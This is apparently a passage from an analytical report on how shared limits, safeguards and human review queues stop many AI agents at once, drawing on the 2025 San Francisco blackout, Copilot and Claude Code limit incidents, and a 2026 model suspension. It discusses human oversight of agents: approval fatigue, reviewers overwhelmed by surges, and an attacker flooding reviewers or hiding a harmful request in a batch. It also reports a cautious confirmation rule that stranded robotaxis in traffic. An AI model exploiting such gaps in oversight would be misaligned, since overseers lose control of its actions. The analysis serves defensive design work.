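None of these limits undoes the agent's earlier steps. A single database can roll back a group of changes if the last one fails, but an agent cannot unsend an email.

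### What brings many agents to their limits

The unit that a rule counts largely determines which common signals can trigger it.

| What the rule counts | A common signal that can bring many agents to the limit |
|---|---|
| Steps | An update that makes agents work in smaller steps |
| Errors | An outage at a service that all the agents call |
| Denied actions | A stricter safety classifier |
| Elapsed time | A slow web service |
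| Tokens | An update that makes the model write more |
| Money | Anything that raises token use, or a price rise |

A price rise affects a cap set in dollars but not one set in tokens. Anthropic's session budgets use public list prices even for customers who have negotiated a discount. If the list price rose, those customers' agents would reach their caps sooner, even if the prices they paid stayed the same.

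The provider may run the failing service, and a provider can also cause the same kind of errors by withdrawing a model. In some Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's server checks the agent's actions. If the server returns no verdict, the program denies the action, and after ten consecutive responses without a verdict it can stop the agent's turn. A fault in that server could therefore stop many agents that had done nothing wrong.

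Agents can also share one quota. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced that Google would enforce a monthly spending limit across a customer's billing account, on top of any caps the customer sets for single projects. One runaway agent could use up the allowance of every other agent on the account. A project cap helps prevent this, but it takes effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for the excess.

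A calendar date can have the same effect even if the agents' work doesn't change. Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reports that Anthropic doubled its usage limits between Christmas and New Year's Eve. When the bonus ended, users complained that they were reaching their limits much faster. Anthropic attributed this to the return of the normal limits, while some users suspected that a recent version of Claude Code was using more tokens.

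### A thousand daily caps

Suppose a thousand deployments each cap their daily spending at 1.5 times the normal amount. They spend evenly from midnight, when the caps reset. One night, the provider releases an update that uses more tokens for the same work. If *c* is the cap and *g* is the new consumption, both as multiples of normal, the agents stop at:

hour of the day = 24 × c ÷ g

| Rise in consumption | When all the agents stop | Spending the cap prevents, as a share of a normal day's |
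|---|---|---|
| 40% | They do not stop | None |
| 60% | 22:30 | 10% |
| 100% | 18:00 | 50% |
| 200% | 12:00 | 150% |

No agent has influenced another, and every cap has worked as its operator intended. But after a 60% rise, each operator loses 90 minutes of service to save a tenth of a normal day's spending. An airline whose agents rebook stranded passengers would probably rather pay that amount than lose the service.

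Real deployments spend at different rates. If their normal use varies with a standard deviation of 10% and consumption doubles, about two-thirds stop between 16:20 and 20:00, and almost all stop by midnight. If consumption rises by 60% instead, about a quarter don't stop that day. Different cap levels would spread the stop times further.

The stop can come long after its cause. If the update that doubles consumption arrives at noon, spending reaches the cap at midnight, just as the cap resets. The agents first stop at 18:00 the next day, 30 hours after the update. An engineer who looks for a change made at 18:00 will not find the update.

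Longer budget periods make the interruption longer. With a monthly cap of 1.5 times normal spending, agents whose consumption doubles on the first of a 30-day month stop at noon on the 23rd and stay stopped for the remaining seven and a half days unless someone intervenes. Caps on single runs, like Anthropic's session budgets, have no common reset, so runs that start at different times tend to stop at different times. But these caps do not limit an operator's total spending.

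### Limits that users reached together in 2026

In March 2026, GitHub twice mistakenly blocked many users of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. According to GitHub's *Copilot update* (2026), the company discovered on 16 March that its rate limiter, which blocks users who consume too much in a given period, had been undercounting tokens from newer models. Correcting the count restored the limits GitHub had originally set, but the newer models used so many tokens that these limits blocked many people whose usage was normal. The block covered all models, so switching to another did not help. GitHub raised the limits over the next three days, but did not say how many people it had blocked.

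It did give figures for the second incident. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that on 27 March a setting meant for internal tests applied to customers for almost two and a half hours. Unexpected limits affected about 32% of active users on the Free plan, 35% on Student, 46% on Pro and 66% on Pro+, while the Business and Enterprise plans were unaffected. These percentages are a rough real-world counterpart to *s*, the share of agents that a common signal stops, but they count users who met an error, not agents that abandoned a task.

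From 26 March, a bug in Anthropic's Claude Code increased users' actual consumption. Anthropic stores text that a model has already processed so that reusing it costs less. In any session that had been idle for more than an hour, the bug deleted the agent's older reasoning before every later request, so the stored text no longer matched and the system had to process it again. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says it believes this explains why users reported using up their limits faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April and reset all subscribers' limits on 23 April. An earlier Anthropic notice, *Model usage attribution issues* (2025), describes a counting error in which some use of the Sonnet model counted as use of Opus. Anthropic reset everyone's limits that time too.

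The evidence on billing changes is weaker. GitHub (2026) announced that all Copilot plans would switch to billing by token consumption on 1 June, and offered customers a preview of their bills. Notebookcheck later reported that subscribers on annual contracts were exhausting their quotas up to four times faster and losing access. GitHub's announcement confirms the date of the change, but it was published before the reported lockouts and so cannot confirm them. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that OpenAI corrected what one of its staff called a "billing mistake" for GPT-6.2, so that users could reach their allowance up to 40% faster. If each task now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, anyone who previously used more than about 71% of it will run out.

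Providers have confirmed that one wrong setting or count can push many customers to their limits at the same time. These cases mostly involve people using coding assistants, often on individual plans, so they are weaker evidence about unattended agents in businesses.

### Retry storms and circuit breakers

When a call to another service fails, an agent's program usually tries again. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code retries temporary failures up to ten times with exponential backoff (each wait is a fixed multiple of the last), so one call can become 11 requests. In a retry storm, repeated requests keep a service overloaded even after the original fault has gone.

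Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. It goes down for ten seconds, so 9,000 requests fail. If the agents retry them all in the same second, along with 900 new ones, the service receives 9,900 requests and at least 8,900 fail. Backoff alone does not solve this, because agents that failed together and wait one, two and then four seconds will also retry together each time.

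Engineers therefore add a random delay, called jitter, to each wait. The service in this example has room for 100 extra requests a second, so it can absorb the 9,000 retries if they arrive evenly over 90 seconds. More generally:

shortest workable spread = failed requests ÷ (capacity − normal load)

In practice the spread should be somewhat longer, because random arrivals bunch together. A service that normally runs close to its capacity needs a very long spread.

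A software circuit breaker sits between an agent and a service and temporarily stops the agent's retries when calls keep failing. While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens and rejects every call for the next 30 seconds without contacting the service. It then becomes half-open and lets one test call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and reopens for another 30 seconds if it fails.

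Unlike a halt condition, a circuit breaker blocks only one service, so an agent that cannot reach the payment system may still be able to update the stock list. But if the program counts each call the breaker rejects as an error, an agent that halts after three errors will halt almost at once, even though the service might have recovered within a minute. The program should instead treat an open breaker as a reason to wait before calling that service again.

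Identical breakers can also synchronise a fleet. If 8,000 of them open together and each waits exactly 30 seconds, they send 8,000 test calls at the same time. If those calls succeed, full traffic returns at once. Random waits spread out the test calls, and a breaker can let traffic back gradually after it closes.

### The surge when everything resumes

In the example of the thousand deployments, every cap resets at midnight, so all the agents resume together. Anthropic advises customers to increase their traffic gradually, because a sharp rise can trigger an "acceleration limit". An operator that restarts all its agents at once may therefore trigger a second stop.

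Random delays help here too. Suppose the deployments have 60,000 paused tasks in total. If each task waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before resuming, about 100 resume per second, with about 130 in the busiest second, and the average delay is only five minutes.

Staggering the starts does not reduce the load once all the tasks are running. If 60,000 tasks each make one call every 20 seconds and run for more than ten minutes, they will soon be making a total of 3,000 calls a second. If the services they use cannot handle that, operators also need to limit how many tasks run at once and queue the rest.

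When consumption has doubled, a daily cap of 1.5 times normal spending stops the agents at 18:00, after three-quarters of a day's work, so the backlog grows by a quarter of a day every day. If the agents work 25% faster to catch up, they reach the cap at 14:24 instead. Someone has to raise the cap or reduce consumption to keep the backlog from growing.

### Checkpoints and safe stopping points

A halted agent may leave a record locked, so that no other program can edit it. It may have changed only 400 of a shop's 1,000 prices, or still have a tax return to file before midnight. A clerk can sort out one case by hand, but a mass halt produces thousands in the same hour. If a thousand travel firms' agents each stop while holding 20 airline seats, 20,000 seats are unavailable until the holds expire. Raising a spending cap may not restart an urgent task in time, since Google warns that a service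 can take up to an hour to return to normal.

To resume properly, an agent needs a checkpoint, a saved record of what it has done and what remains. In a reply to GitHub, one user described a rate limit interrupting a helper agent that was working in a separate copy of the user's code. When the user typed "continue", the agent lost track of that copy and restarted the job from scratch in the main one.

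A good checkpoint records each outside action just before it and again after. If the record contains only the entry made before paying invoice 311, the agent should check with the payment service whether the money went through before it tries again. Anthropic's session budgets support this kind of record because a paused session still accepts the results of actions already in progress. For example, if the agent placed an order just before reaching the cap, the confirmation still enters its history.

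Ideally, an agent stops where nothing is half done, such as between two invoices. This requires a soft limit below the hard one. At the soft limit, the agent starts no new work, finishes the current invoice, releases its locks and writes a handover note. The gap between the two limits is a reserve that has to cover the most expensive route to the next safe stopping point. If that route takes 12 calls at five cents each, the reserve should be at least 60 cents. But an update that doubles consumption and stops the whole fleet also doubles the cost of those 12 calls, so a reserve based on normal costs will be too small.

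Resumption needs testing under the conditions of a mass halt. Anthropic's caching bug passed the company's reviews and automated tests partly because it affected only sessions idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. After a six-hour halt, every paused session would have been idle that long.

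## Requests to human reviewers that arrive all at once

An agent that escalates has to wait until a person reads its request, whereas one that reaches a daily spending cap can start again when the cap resets. When thousands of agents escalate at once, the wait depends on how many reviewers are available. The best-documented case involves driverless taxis, whose operator had to explain it to a regulator.

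### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistance worker in an operations centre to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 23:00. At about 17:00, confirmation requests rose far above their normal volume. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55. Over the eleven hours, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove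 on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

Not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo noted that the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or a crowded merge. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account, reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, which averaged almost two for each car in the area.

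The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stop counts as resolved once the car drives on, whether it lasted three minutes or fifty. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The city gave its side in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments.

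| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account, from SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals, with no notable trouble for some hours | |
| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline at about this time |
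| 17:00 | Confirmation requests surge | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking fire crews on Grant Avenue, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Service suspended | |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Cars park or return to depots | The largest number of incident reports comes in |

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

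Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had earlier told the commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". City records list three such cases for the fire department, including one that held up an ambulance. SFMTA believes its counts are too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout.

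### How a cautious rule blocked the streets

Waymo introduced the confirmation check during its early deployment, out of what it called an abundance of caution. The company says the check worked in smaller outages, when presumably only a few cars requested confirmation at the same time. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles by December 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and hundreds of them encountered dark traffic signals on the evening of the blackout.

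The long waits for an answer mattered more because of where the cars stopped. A car stopped at a junction holds up everyone behind it, including other robotaxis, while one stopped at the kerb inconveniences only its passenger. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded cars were blocking one another. The stoppages began with a common signal, but this blocking made them partly a cascade.

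Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right, although the confirmation rule is also software, and Waymo has since changed how the cars apply it.

It is less clear whether Waymo had too few people or organised their work badly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, 70 people would each have handled an average of about nine an hour over eleven hours. The evening peak was surely much busier, and the same people also served other cities. Still, these numbers are consistent with Smith's suggestion that robotaxi firms sort and assign requests badly once requests exceed their capacity,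 which makes delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received that evening. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven self-driving vehicle companies the office investigated refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

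### Five reviewers and 8,000 requests

Suppose five reviewers work around the clock and each handles 30 requests an hour. Together they can answer 150 an hour, which is more than enough when 100 arrive. Then a common signal triggers escalation in 8,000 agents, the number that stopped together in the earlier example of a 10,000-agent fleet.

If no other requests came in, the reviewers would need 8,000 ÷ 150, or about 53 hours. If the usual 100 an hour continue, only 50 an hour of their capacity is free for the backlog:

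time to clear the queue = 8,000 ÷ (150 − 100) = 160 hours

Reviewers need 160 hours, almost a week, to empty the queue after a surge of 8,000 requests, and the order in which they work decides who waits longest. If they answer the oldest requests first, they finish the 8,000 after 53 hours, but by then about 5,300 newer requests are waiting. An agent that asks an ordinary question just after the surge waits more than two days because of an event unrelated to its task. If reviewers answer new requests first, ordinary work continues as before, but the last of the 8,000 agents waits for most of a week.

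Waiting agents can also make the queue longer by repeating their questions. If 8,000 agents each ask again every hour, 8,000 duplicates an hour arrive at a centre that can answer 150, so the software has to recognise and discard them.

The calculation applies to one review centre that serves all the agents, as Waymo's does. In a language-model fleet, many operators have their own reviewers. A shop owner with four agents can answer four requests in eight minutes. Long queues form at large operators with few reviewers, and at any outside company that reviews requests for many operators. Even the shop owner may have to wait if the answer depends on a fact that only the payment service can confirm, because thousands of other owners will be calling it too.

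### Why the usual staffing rules fail

A standard staffing rule for call centres would recommend about five reviewers. At 100 requests an hour, with each reviewer handling 30, the work would keep 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3, people busy. The rule adds a margin equal to the square root of that number, 1.8, which gives 5.1. If requests arrive independently and vary in length in the usual way, about a third of them wait, and the average wait is under half a minute. More than 150 would arrive in an hour only about once in a century.

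This rule depends on the average, which a surge that comes once in 1,000 hours raises only from 100 requests an hour to 108. A manager would therefore hire at most one more person. Yet with five reviewers, the queue would be backed up 16% of the time.

Growth makes this worse. Independent requests even out in a large centre, so the rule lets it run with a thinner margin for its size. This makes the centre more efficient on ordinary days but removes most of the spare capacity it would need to clear a surge. With a hundred times as many agents, the work would keep 333 people busy, and the rule would recommend 352. They could answer 10,560 requests an hour, while the normal flow would be 10,000. A signal that triggered 800,000 escalations would then take about 60 days to clear, compared with less than a week at the small centre.

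Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote-assistance centre when requests arrive in large batches. In their example, a single car sends a whole batch by simulating many possible versions of the road ahead and asking several people at once what to do in each. Most theory on large service centres lets the arrival rate and the number of staff grow together, but Daw and colleagues let batch size grow with the number of staff. The queue then behaves like the water level in a reservoir, which jumps with each storm and drains in between. They caution that a bell curve may describe the extremes of such a queue poorly.

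They concluded from the performance of the cars of the time that remote centres need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would. Even if that is true in normal operation, a centre with so few people may be unable to cope with a blackout. If each of the 829 cars had carried a safety driver, each driver would have had to deal with only one dark signal at a time.

The invented centre would need 270 reviewers to answer all 8,000 requests within an hour, along with the usual requests for that hour, and 265 of them would usually have nothing to do. If it had eight hours, it would need 37 reviewers. Insurance Journal reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the U.S. road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A reserve of people who normally do other work may be affordable, but they would have to know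 the job already.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Control rooms had a version of this problem, which engineers call an alarm flood, long before there were AI agents. A single fault in a refinery can push many temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits, and each may set off its own alarm.

On 24 July 1994, a process upset at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, ended in an explosion and fires. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process, and the operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's safety regulator, the excessive number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective. An entry in an accident database kept by the European Union's Joint Research Centre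 says that too many alarms overwhelmed them.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes from the accident that a plant should have no more alarms than its control-room operator can effectively monitor, and that the necessary response to each alarm should be documented. For agents, the equivalent would be to limit how many escalations can reach one reviewer in an hour and to decide beforehand what the agents do when the limit is reached. With a limit alone, the excess escalations would still be waiting, but in the agents instead of on the reviewer's screen.

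The operators at Milford Haven needed to find the one shut valve that had caused all those alarms. A reviewer with 8,000 requests similarly needs to find what caused them, and reading them one by one is a poor way to do it. After the first 20 about the same payment error, it is more useful to find out what has happened to the payment service than to keep reading.

### How closely people read what they approve

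The queue calculation assumes that reviewers keep spending two minutes on each request. Under pressure, they could spend only ten seconds. Five reviewers would then clear the 8,000 requests in less than five hours, but they would approve almost anything.

Even without a surge, people tend to stop paying attention to repeated requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

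Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding session. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

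Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that classifier the default, so it stood to benefit if people did badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The post also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

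Independent but less precise evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

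*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage that agents did to users' files. The user's review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reviewer might have been unable to tell whether it was safe.

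These studies examined one person handling a steady stream of varied requests, and none tested a surge. Thousands of nearly identical requests would probably wear reviewers down faster. If 80 of the 8,000 requests deserved a refusal and reviewers caught 5% of those, they would approve the other 76.

Long approval records can also mislead an operator. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If reviewers approved the last thousand requests of some kind, that is weak evidence either that the check can be dropped or that it protects anyone.

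### Asking less often

Reviewers can give each request more attention when agents make fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number. An agent can ask only before it leaves its sandbox, which by Anthropic's count reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. A user can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Standing rules, such as one that always allows payments below £50, reduce requests further, but a permission set in advance may not fit a later context, according to an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

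All of this helps on ordinary days, but it can make the surge worse if the operator then cuts its reviewing staff. Suppose the invented centre's normal flow falls by 84%, from 100 requests an hour to 16. One reviewer can now handle the flow, with capacity for 14 more requests an hour. However, the sandbox and the standing rules probably do not cover the common signal, because it is unusual, so all 8,000 agents may still send requests. At that spare rate, the single reviewer would need about 570 hours, or almost 24 days, to clear them.

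Waymo's main remedy avoids this by reducing the surge itself. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests at dark traffic signals. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo product director told the city hearing that cars in such a region would not need to contact remote assistance. This should work well in the next blackout if someone marks the region in time.

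*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how holiday traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 stood still for so long that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. By August the company was in 15 cities, and according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026), its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

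Waymo's other new tool is an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An operator could extend such an alert to all requests, since it can count them without knowing their cause. In the invented centre about eight arrive every five minutes, so an alert at 30 would almost never go off by chance. The alert helps more when a surge builds slowly. In San Francisco, signals had been dark for five hours before the requests overwhelmed the staff, and Waymo had known since at least 15:00 that its own facilities had lost power. With an earlier warning, Waymo could have brought cars in before they got stuck. If all 8,000 requests arrive in the same minute, the alert can only prompt the operator to stop answering them individually.

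### One answer for thousands of agents

Batching means answering many matching requests with one decision. Suppose 7,200 of the 8,000 requests fall into 20 groups that each take a reviewer 15 minutes, and the other 800 need individual answers. The total is about 32 hours of work for one person. If new requests keep arriving at the usual rate, the centre clears the queue in about 19 hours instead of 160. If all the requests were the same, it could finish within the hour.

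When reviewers batch requests, one human error reaches every agent in the group. If reviewers decide each of the 8,000 requests separately and are wrong 2% of the time, they make about 160 mistakes. If one person decides for all of them, there is a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of 8,000. The average is the same, but the mistakes all come together, as with a shared safeguard. Batching frees enough time for the operator to add a second reviewer for each group. If that person catches half of the first one's mistakes, the chance of 8,000 mistakes falls to 1%.

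In a case that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites from federal accident investigators, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistance agent. Waymo says its cars can reject a suggestion, but this one did not. If the same answer had gone to every car that asked about a stopped bus that morning, it might have endangered children across the city.

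Marking a blackout is also a batched decision, since one entry changes how every car in the region behaves. If the marked area is too large, cars could be less likely to ask a human reviewer at junctions where the lights are working but a car has failed to detect them.

Software that batches requests should group them by the facts that determine the answer, such as the service, the amount and whether the agent can undo the action. Two agents may ask in the same words whether to retry a payment after an unknown error, when only one of them is using a service that recognises duplicates. The other agent's retry could charge the customer twice. An attacker might also try to slip a harmful request into a large harmless group, so some requests, such as payments to new accounts, should stay out of batches altogether.

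### Which requests come first, and what the agent does meanwhile

Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, can prevent much of the harm, though it does not shorten the queue. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 requests are urgent. If reviewers answer those first, they finish them in under three hours. Without triage, the average urgent request would wait about 27 hours.

In San Francisco, the mayor did some of the triage. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces his text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. The first, sent at 17:46, reported a car blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Dispatchers were on hold with the hotline at the time. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The company has since set up a system for prioritising problems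 and trained more hotline staff. At the same hearing, it declined to reveal the ratio of remote agents to cars or when it would increase its capacity, so the city can't judge whether these changes will be enough.

Reviewers need reliable information about urgency to triage requests. An agent can report a deadline, the money at stake and what it is blocking, but if urgent requests get faster answers, operators have a reason to label everything urgent. A review company that serves many firms could limit each one's share of urgent labels. The order in which reviewers answer requests may also matter when agents depend on one another. Smith points out that clearing a traffic jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as a separate case.

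Setting what an agent does while it waits is the only remedy that works however long the queue gets. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot reach a remote operator in time. Smith argues that a car arguably does not deserve the industry's label for cars that can drive without a human fallback if it simply pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, would have let the cars proceed without the extra check. That might have been the better rule for this blackout, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals successfully. But Waymo has not said how often its remote agents told a car not to go, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the check provided.

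The right default for a software agent when no reviewer responds depends on the task. An agent waiting for approval to buy airline seats can release the ones it is holding. An agent updating prices can finish the products it already has permission to change. A hospital pharmacy's agent that cannot get approval for an insulin order should phone the pharmacist, because the delay is dangerous. Silence should never count as approval, because an attacker could then get any request through by flooding the reviewers.

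Operators need such defaults even if they have plenty of staff. Koopman told Insurance Journal that an earthquake would have been a problem, and called the blackout "a shot across the bow". If it had also taken down the mobile networks, no remote agent could have answered, and every car that needed a confirmation would have had to rely on its default.

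## Withdrawal of a whole model and the load it moves elsewhere

A driverless car that gets no answer from a reviewer can still follow a default rule. But when a provider withdraws a model, every agent built on it loses the part that makes its decisions, so any default rule has to be in the surrounding program. An operator can move the work to another model, but thousands of other operators may be doing the same in the same hour.

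### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon report described earlier, the US government imposed export controls on both.

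According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running.

Willison (2026) recorded the moment of the cutoff in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. His script sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. Attempt 36 returned a greeting, and attempt 37 returned a "not found" error with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. IsDown (2026), a service that copies other companies' status pages, lists the time of Anthropic's public notice.

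| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 20:50 | A notice of the suspension appears on Anthropic's status page |
| 12 June, 21:57 | Fable 5 answers Willison for the last time |
| 12 June, 21:59 | Willison's next request fails |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
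| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Someone who saw the notice immediately had a little over an hour to close open tasks cleanly, if their access lasted as long as Willison's. It was a Friday evening, and an agent working unattended would have had no warning. Retrying would not have helped, and a program that reads only the error code would not have picked up the advice about Opus 4.8.

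The common signal in the earlier calculations stopped 80% of the agents that encountered it. Withdrawing the model stops all of them, because neither chance nor an operator's instructions can keep an agent running on an unavailable model. Anthropic's shutdown was a safeguard applied to every account at once, although a government triggered it. The shutdown would have looked like an outage to an agent's program, and the program's own halt conditions would have determined what happened next.

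National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic complied but objected, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model releases. Anthropic had added the classifier described earlier by the time the government lifted the controls.

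### Why an order about some users stopped everyone

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Anthropic therefore could not have satisfied the order by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order covered access by a French engineer in Chicago as well as by one in Lyon.

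Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could either switch the model off for everyone or leave it on for people the order excluded. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that a provider with citizenship records could have blocked only the foreign nationals. It adds that the provider would have to make sure its resellers and customers did the same, which is far harder.

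Agents complicate the check further because a request to the model comes from a program under a company's account, and the person who benefits from the answer may be any employee or customer. Blocking only companies that employ foreign nationals would not have preserved much access either. If 50 people at a firm can use an agent, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a foreign national, the probability that all 50 are citizens is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so nearly every firm of that size would lose the model.

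Which part of a fleet a provider can stop separately depends on what the provider knows about its users. Mythos 5 came back for some US organizations on 26 June, while Fable 5 remained off for everyone. Mythos 5 had a short list of vetted customers, so the government could approve some of them by name. Anthropic said the recalled model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and nobody could have reviewed them individually.

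Finer controls would also create problems. Forrester notes that legal, privacy, personnel and security teams would have to agree on what nationality data to collect and who may see it. The nationality check would also be another shared safeguard that could produce false positives. If a faulty update marked every user with an expired passport as a foreign national, agents at many firms would lose the model at the same time, even without a government order.

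### What customers and their agents did

The suspension probably interrupted little established work. Forrester thought it unlikely to affect large companies substantially because most had not yet built the model into their products. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) and *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない？* (2026), by the Japanese trade journalist 石川, similarly noted that the model had been live for only three days. All three reasoned from the short time the model had been available, and none reported a survey of customers.

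Security teams had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the halt cut short companies' work using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

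The one fairly specific account of what happened to agents comes from Cosmic, a software vendor whose customers build agents on its platform. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic says it automatically moved every agent and workflow from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and claims there was no downtime. The company is praising its own service, and its account doesn't show whether the agents' work was as good after the move. But the method is simple enough to be believable, since Cosmic controlled the setting that specifies each agent's model.

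Those agents did not return to Fable 5 on 1 July. Cosmic told customers that an agent would stay on Opus 4.8 until someone changed its setting. Some of the load that a withdrawal moves may therefore stay on the replacement model, and an operator who never noticed the switch could still be running a weaker model months later.

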